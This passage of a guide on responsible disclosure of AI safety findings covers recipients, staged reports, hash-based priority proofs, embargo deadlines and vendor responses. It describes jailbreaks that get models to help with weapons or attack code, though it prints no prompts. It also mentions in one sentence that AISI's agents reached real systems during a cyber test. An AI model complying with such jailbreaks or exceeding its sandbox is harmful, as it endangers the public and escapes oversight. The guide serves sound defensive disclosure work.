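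In July 2026 he instead said he had a universal jailbreak but withheld it, and he invited experts to contact him privately. His claim is unconfirmed, and it isn't publicly clear who replied, whether any developer received the technique, or whether anyone fixed the flaw.

Withholding the technique was clearly better than posting it. Pliny's offer was also more effective than a stranger's would have been, because developers and researchers already follow him. He may also have had a good reason to avoid the official weapons programs, which require a permanent NDA.

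The offer does badly on most of the other tests, though. An outside expert can judge a jailbreak but can't repair the model. Nobody had to answer, keep records or explain what they did with the technique. An open invitation also reverses the identity check, because strangers approach the finder, who has to work out which are genuine. Impostors have the most reason to persist. The post also made Pliny a target by making public that the technique existed and who had it.

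Barton-Cooper handled a similar problem more carefully. Starting in September 2025, he reported his jailbreak through official channels and personal contacts to the affected developers he could reach. He eventually published a general account of it, with results for 23 models from seven companies but without the prompt. AI safety institutes and affected developers can apply for the full version by giving their name, organization and intended use.

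This gave the people who could fix the flaw a head start and limited who could ask for more. Some developers fixed the problem, but others kept releasing models that had it. Barton-Cooper also had to vet applicants himself, and he took it as a sign that something was missing from the system that an independent researcher had to make such decisions.

Pliny had meanwhile developed a jailbreak based on similar techniques, without knowing about Barton-Cooper's. Keeping a prompt secret therefore gives a finder some time, but perhaps not much, and the finder should use it to reach the developer rather than wait for experts to get in touch.

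An unknown finder has even less to gain from copying Pliny's offer. Real experts get many such claims and may ignore one from an account they don't know, so a larger share of the replies would come from people the finder should avoid.

### Recipients for four invented findings

#### A jailbreak that affects three companies

Suppose one prompt gets detailed help with chemical weapons from models made by Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. The first choice is CERT/CC, which handled the 2025 jailbreaks and can contact all three companies after receiving one report. Its weakness is chemistry, so the report should say that a specialist needs to judge the answers. The finder should withhold the prompt until CERT/CC has explained what it would publish.

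If CERT/CC declines, the finder can write to the safety mailboxes at Anthropic and SpaceXAI, and ask Anthropic to pass the finding to Google through the Frontier Model Forum. The order matters because a finder who writes to Anthropic first might need its written permission before going to CERT/CC.

#### A fine-tuned open model with a dangerous skill

In this case, the finder has trained an open-weight model further and discovered that it is now very good at breaking into computer networks. The only copy is on the finder's own drive, where it does no harm, and no company can patch it. Others need to know that inexpensive further training can produce this skill.

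The first choice is a government AI institute, such as AISI in the UK or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US. Its staff can judge whether the skill is real and warn several developers at once. The finder should offer a description and test results but not the weights. If the institute asks for the weights, the finder should hesitate to share them, because AISI's agents reached real systems during a cyber test in July 2026.

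The fallback is METR or another evaluator with experience of testing hacking skills. It has less reach than a government but could confirm the result and help the finder get an official's attention. The finder should also tell the company that made the original model, in general terms, that further training can bring out this skill, so the company can test for it before the next release. A finder who has already uploaded the weights should take them down before contacting anyone.

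#### A biological design tool

If a finder builds a tool that seems to make it much easier to redesign a dangerous virus, IBBIS is the best first contact because it already controls access to the data on redesigned toxins. Before offering the file, the finder should ask whether IBBIS would also store this tool.

The fallback is SecureBio, which may be better at judging whether the tool works but is less suited to keeping it. A finder in the United States might try SecureBio first, because it is American and IBBIS is in Geneva, so sharing the tool with SecureBio may raise fewer export-control problems. A first message that describes only the general danger avoids the export-control problem with either group.

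If the tool belongs to someone else and is already public, its maintainer and the hosting site become the first choice.

#### A training insight

The last finder has discovered an inexpensive change to training that makes models much more capable. Developers are a poor first choice because they would gain the most from using it.

A better first choice is one experienced person at an evaluator such as METR. The finder should tell that person the result but not the method. The person can judge what such an improvement would mean and has no model of their own to train with it. Evaluators depend on developers for access to models, so the finder should get a promise not to share the information without permission. If even the result would reveal too much, the finder should first ask only whether the person is willing to keep something secret.

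The fallback is to send AISI or CAISI the result, again without the method. Officials can use the result to plan for faster progress without knowing how the method works. The finder can also take longer to choose a recipient than with the jailbreak, because the delay doesn't leave users exposed to a flaw.

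## Writing the report, sending it and dealing with silence

Once a finder has chosen a recipient, the safest way to disclose the finding is in stages. The first message shows that the problem is serious without explaining the method. The finder sends the method once a named person has replied, the finder has confirmed who they are, and the two have agreed on a secure channel. The finder sends files last, and only if the recipient can't do the work without them.

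Most reports never get as far as files, since a developer usually needs only the prompt to reproduce a jailbreak.

### The first message

The first message can be very short. For a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks, it might read:

> Subject: Safety report, reply requested
>
> I have found a technique that gets your current model to write working attack code. It worked on the second attempt, in your app, on 10 January. It also works on models from two other developers. I have not published it. I plan to publish a general notice, without the technique, on 25 February. Who should receive the details, and how can I send them securely?

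The subject line leaves out details of the finding because email encryption usually leaves subject lines readable. The message doesn't mention payment because a company could mistake that for a condition. The date applies only to the general notice, so the finder never threatens to release the technique.

### What the report should contain

Staff who triage reports need enough detail to reproduce the problem and rank it against others. The table shows what to include at each stage.

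| Item | First message | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| System | Product or model | Exact version, settings, date and time |
| Access route | App or developer interface | The same, plus any other company's product involved, and the country |
| Steps to reproduce | None | The full method, with failed attempts |
| Impact | The kind of harm, in one sentence | Who could do what with it, and any specialist's opinion |
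| Others affected | How many developers | Their names, and which of them know |
| Publicity | Whether it is public | What the finder plans to publish, and when |
| Finder | A contact address | Whether the finder wants credit or anonymity |

FLARE-AI's form asks for most of this, so it can serve as a checklist even for someone who sends the report by email.

Most importantly, the report should leave out the harmful answers. A description of them is enough, or an excerpt without the quantities, names or code that make it useful. The finder should also remove other people's personal data, passwords, account keys and the name of any employee who helped informally. A black box drawn over text in a PDF may leave the text underneath, so it is safer to delete the passage before making the PDF.

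SecureBio's rule for its own reports on AI models is to withhold hazardous material but state whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. A finder can also tell the reader that something is missing and how much it matters, for example by writing, "I removed two steps from this answer; a chemist who saw them thought they would work."

### Proving priority with a hash

A finder who keeps quiet for two months may worry that somebody else will announce the discovery first. The cryptographic hash in their log also lets them prove later that they already had the file, without showing it to anyone now.

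SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file or piece of text into a string of 64 characters. The same input always produces the same string, and even a tiny change produces a completely different one. For example, the string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to recover a file from its string, or to make a second file with the same string.

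Suppose the finder hashes the report on 11 January and emails the resulting string to an evaluator, who keeps the email. In March another researcher announces the same technique. The finder then shows the report to someone both sides trust, who hashes it and gets the same string, so the finder must have had that exact file by 11 January.

A short or predictable file is easy to guess. If it contained only the name of the affected company, an outsider could hash the names of all the likely companies and look for a match. The finder can prevent this by adding 32 random hexadecimal characters to the end of the file. There are 2^128 possible strings of that length, far too many to try. The finder then has to keep the file unchanged, because saving it again in a word processor may change the hash.

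The hash doesn't show that the technique works, that the finder discovered it rather than copied it, or that nobody else had it earlier. A dishonest person could also hash 50 different predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

The bigger problem with a hazardous finding is that someone has to see the file to check the proof. The finder should therefore hash a general description and the method separately. They can later publish the description to support their claim and show the method only to a trusted referee. Sending the hashes to one person is better than posting them with a boast, which would tell everyone there is something to steal.

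### Encryption, copies and deletion

The finder can encrypt the report with the recipient's public key, or put it in an encrypted archive and give the password over the phone. If the password is in the same email, anyone who gets hold of that email can open the archive. The file name shouldn't describe the contents, and a finder who wants to stay anonymous should check the document's properties for their own name.

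Disappearing messages are a poor choice because the finder may later need to show what they sent and when. One encrypted copy of the report, kept offline, is enough.

The finder should ask the recipient to delete the material by a stated date. A developer has a good reason to keep the prompt for testing later models but rarely needs to keep the harmful answers, so the request should treat the two separately. The finder can't inspect the recipient's backups and has to trust that the material was deleted, but a written confirmation at least shows that somebody considered the request.

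### Setting the embargo

Disclosure deadlines vary in software security. According to CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, vendors and coordinators commonly acknowledge a report within 24 to 48 hours, and disclosure usually follows after 45 to 90 days. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, allows 120 days. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), which covers flaws the evaluator finds in AI systems, generally allows no more than 60 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, cuts the company's disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious software flaws that its models find.

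| Organization | Usual period | If attackers are using the flaw | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably shorter | Negotiable |
| Transluce | Up to 60 days | Not stated | By agreement, if the developer is trying to fix it |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days if serious, otherwise 45 | 7 days | 14 days on request, if a fix is in progress |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days | None |

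#### CERT/CC

CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organization and doubts that a shorter one would help. It publishes flaws even without a patch because the people who find them may otherwise feel they have to go public to force the vendor to act.

Some of CERT/CC's rules suit ordinary bugs better than dangerous jailbreaks. It will probably publish sooner if a threat is especially serious, but the finder of a weapons jailbreak may want the opposite. Before publication, it may share details with anyone it trusts who can help with a solution, including unaffected vendors, outside experts and its sponsors. Before handing over the method, the finder should ask for a shorter list of recipients and a notice that leaves the method out. CERT/CC also normally gives the finder's name to the affected companies, so anyone who doesn't want that has to say so.

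#### Transluce and AEF-1

Transluce applies the 60-day limit to what it calls security vulnerabilities, which include universal jailbreaks and the most severe weaknesses involving cyberattacks or biology. It handles most other problems with a model's behavior, such as flattery or deception, case by case, based on whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or only keep people from choosing a safer product.

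That distinction is sensible, but universal jailbreaks are hard to classify under it. Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it has a specific, feasible technical fix, and developers disagree about whether jailbreaks have one.

Transluce's policy lets it withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as instructions for chemical or biological weapons, especially when nobody can patch the system. The 60-day deadline therefore doesn't commit it to publishing a dangerous prompt.

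Transluce wrote the policy to meet AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside tests of AI. The forum is a group of independent evaluators. According to Transluce, the standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they discover. Transluce doesn't mention a required number of days. A lone finder doesn't have to follow AEF-1, but can ask an evaluator that has adopted it for its disclosure policy before sharing anything.

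#### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic explains that older policies assumed a bug took months to fix and that nobody else was likely to find it in the meantime. Models can now help write the fix, and when one model finds a bug, someone using another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company says it is seeing more of these rediscoveries, though it gives no figures.

The longer an embargo lasts, the more likely it is that somebody else will find the same flaw before it ends. If the chance of that is 10 percent each month, it is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 percent, over three months. If the monthly chance is 30 percent, the three-month chance is about 66 percent, so somebody else will probably know about the flaw before a three-month embargo ends, and keeping it secret will then offer less protection.

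It is less clear whether software maintainers can keep up. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that Anthropic is still holding serious reports that have passed even its 90-day deadline, and is giving the maintainers another 30 days. A shorter deadline may push some maintainers to act, but it won't give volunteers more time to write and test a patch.

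The deadlines Anthropic sets for other organizations, such as 30 days to fix a serious flaw, also don't apply when someone reports a flaw to Anthropic. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally covers only flaws the company finds in other people's software. Reports from outsiders fall under Anthropic's older disclosure policy, which requires written permission.

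### Why a software deadline fits model behavior poorly

Rediscovery is a problem for jailbreaks too, as the similar techniques of Barton-Cooper and Pliny the Liberator show. This is a strong reason to warn developers quickly, but a weaker one to publish the technique.

When a disclosure deadline passes without a software patch, administrators can use the published details to switch off a feature or watch for attacks. But chatbot users can do very little to protect themselves from a published jailbreak, and the victim of an attack planned with a chatbot may never have used one.

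It is also hard to say when a company has fixed a model. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5, for example, may miss up to 1 percent of attempts to use the technique it was built to block. If it missed exactly 1 percent at random, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic has said it suspects no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Old jailbreaks can also return in later models, as Kuszmar's did.

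A finder should set a date for publishing a general notice but not for publishing the method. The notice still puts pressure on a slow company because it can include the date of the report and the company's response. For a jailbreak, 45 to 60 days is a reasonable starting point, and the finder can shorten it if others appear to be using the technique.

### A case from first message to publication

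In this invented case, a finder discovers a jailbreak that gets models from three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, to write working attack code. All three companies publish an address for jailbreak reports, so the finder writes to them directly. CERT/CC would also be a good first recipient for a flaw like this, and the finder keeps it in reserve. An evaluator has agreed to hold the hashes and a general description.

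| Day | Date in 2027 | What has happened | What the finder does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 January | The report is ready | Sends the first message to all three companies, with a notice planned for 25 February |
| 2 | 13 January | Alder and Birch reply; Cedar sends an automated receipt | Confirms both contacts and sends them the method |
| 7 | 18 January | Cedar is silent | Sends a reminder and tries another published contact |
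| 15 | 26 January | Cedar is still silent | Reports to CERT/CC, which accepts the case and sets 12 March for publication |
| 21 | 1 February | Alder says it has fixed the flaw | Asks what the fix covers |
| 24 | 4 February | Birch disputes the severity | Asks for its reasons in writing |
| 30 | 10 February | Cedar has not answered CERT/CC | Writes to a government AI institute |
| 46 | 26 February | CERT/CC shares a draft note | Checks that the draft doesn't reveal the method |
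| 60 | 12 March | CERT/CC publishes | Publishes a general notice |

The finder moves the notice from 25 February to 12 March so that Cedar gets 45 days from CERT/CC's first attempt to contact it. Alder and Birch lose nothing by the delay. If attackers started using the jailbreak, the finder would abandon the schedule and warn the companies, CERT/CC and the government the same day.

#### The company that fixes it

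Alder's reply is good news, but "fixed" could mean only that Alder has blocked one exact wording. The finder should ask which models the fix covers, whether staff tried variations of the prompt, and whether they will test future models with the same prompt. Transluce sometimes holds back a few examples from its reports so that it can check whether a fix solves the wider problem. The finder can do the same with one variation, but should get Alder's permission before trying it and give it to Alder afterwards.

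#### The company that disputes it

Birch says other public models can write the same code, so the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new. Birch may be right. The finder should ask Birch which models it compared so that the evaluator can repeat the comparison without the finder producing more attack code. If the result supports Birch, the finder should tell Alder and CERT/CC that the problem is less serious than it seemed.

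If the result doesn't support Birch, the finder can include both views in the notice. CERT/CC publishes vendors' statements even when they contradict its own assessment. When Anthropic reports a software flaw, it generally accepts the maintainer's view of its severity. That makes sense for a maintainer who knows how people use the code, but Birch is judging its own safeguards, so the finder has less reason to defer to it.

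VulnCheck may drop its embargo if a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, but the finder shouldn't copy that rule here. Publishing the method because Birch refused to act would also expose Cedar, and might help someone bypass Alder's fix.

#### The company that never replies

Before sending Cedar a reminder, the finder should check that the address is still current. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) records that its research team emailed a jailbreak report to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, and got no meaningful feedback. By then Anthropic's bounty policy listed a different mailbox for jailbreaks, which may partly explain the silence. The team then wrote to individual safety researchers at addresses listed on Anthropic's papers. One replied, received a detailed report and promised to pass it to the right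 teams. OpenAI answered the researchers within days of getting their report.

If the reminder fails, the finder can go to a coordinator. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* notes that some people instead warn the unresponsive vendor and then publish an advisory, but a coordinator gives the company another chance to reply to someone it may recognize. Fifteen days is long enough to wait, and Anthropic will also aim to bring in a coordinator at that point under its new policy.

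The finder should tell the government institute that one company has fixed the flaw, another disputes it and a third, Cedar, hasn't replied to the finder or CERT/CC. The finder should also ask whether the institute has a contact at Cedar. The message doesn't need to include the method, because officials can ask Cedar to read the report it already has.

Cedar may have fixed the flaw without replying, as SpaceXAI may have done with Barton-Cooper's jailbreak. The notice should therefore say that Cedar did not respond, not that the technique still works there. This is more accurate and avoids telling attackers which company to try.

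#### The public notice

The notice can name the affected products, describe the kind of harm in general terms, and give the date of each report and reply. It can also suggest precautions, such as limiting what an agent built on one of these models can access. The finder should show the draft to the companies and correct any mistakes, but the companies shouldn't be able to remove an accurate statement because it embarrasses them. SecureBio does the same when it shows developers its reports before publication.

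A real case followed a similar course until its last step. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes flaws in systems that let AI agents make purchases. The research team notified Google, CoralOS and Fetch.ai on 6 July 2026 and set a 90-day embargo, ending on 4 October. Google's bounty program declined the reports, and the other two had not answered when the team published its preprint. The preprint left out the working attacks and the exact location of each flaw in the code.

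The team planned to release everything when the embargo ended. That is defensible for flaws in software that people can fix or stop using, but someone who finds a jailbreak should release only the general notice.

### Going to a journalist

A journalist can sometimes get an answer from a company that ignores a stranger. Contacting one makes sense after the company, a coordinator and a government body have all failed to act, and only if no contract forbids it. The journalist needs the dated messages and an expert who can confirm the problem is real, but doesn't need the method. The finder should agree on confidentiality and timing before describing anything, since a journalist who hasn't agreed to an embargo is free to publish at once.

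The finder won't control the story or its headline. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), published in *Newsweek* on 25 November, described work by the company Alt Security. The flaws were in other companies' software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic created and later gave to an independent foundation. Alt Security's co-founder said the flaws came mainly from how developers had used the standard. According to the article, the researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's systems, though someone who read only the headline would probably think they had.

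Alt Security handled the details well. It publicly identified five flaws that already had fixes and gave only a rough count of the dozens it had reported privately, many of which were still unfixed. Readers learned that the problem was wider without getting a list of targets. The company sells security services, so it had an obvious interest in the publicity, which a finder with nothing to sell would not have.

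### Publishing everything

In spring 2026, a frustrated researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse released details of six unpatched flaws in Microsoft products, along with working attacks. He claimed that he had first gone through the proper channel and that Microsoft had dismissed his report, according to SC Media's *Another PoC exploit released by ‘BlueHammer’ leaker after Microsoft dispute*. Microsoft says in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that nobody gave it the details of the recently published flaws before their release. Both accounts may be true if his original report was about a different flaw.

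Publishing the flaws prompted Microsoft to begin releasing patches and other protections. But attackers used at least three of the flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash*. Microsoft also disabled his accounts on its reporting portal and on GitHub, which it owns, so he could no longer report anything else through the normal channel.

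On 27 May Microsoft said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Many security researchers took this as a threat against people who publish flaws. Microsoft clarified on 1 June that it did not intend to pursue people for conducting or publishing security research, though it would work with law enforcement when someone broke the law and caused real harm. The researcher suggested that Microsoft had already taken legal action against him.

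In September he identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri. *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) reported that he had worked at Microsoft's security response center. It also described his account of being fired and of a lawsuit. He released another exploit that month, according to *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026). By 13 November he had published another Windows attack, according to *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'* (Arghire, 2026).

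His history with Microsoft makes him an unusual example, since most lone finders aren't fighting a former employer. But the harm to Microsoft's customers didn't depend on his motives. Those customers could at least install the patches once Microsoft released them, while the public would have no patch for a working weapons jailbreak if someone published one.

Full publication is easiest to justify when attackers already have the method and defenders need the details to stop them. A finder whose only reason to publish is anger at being ignored can publish the dates of the unanswered messages instead.
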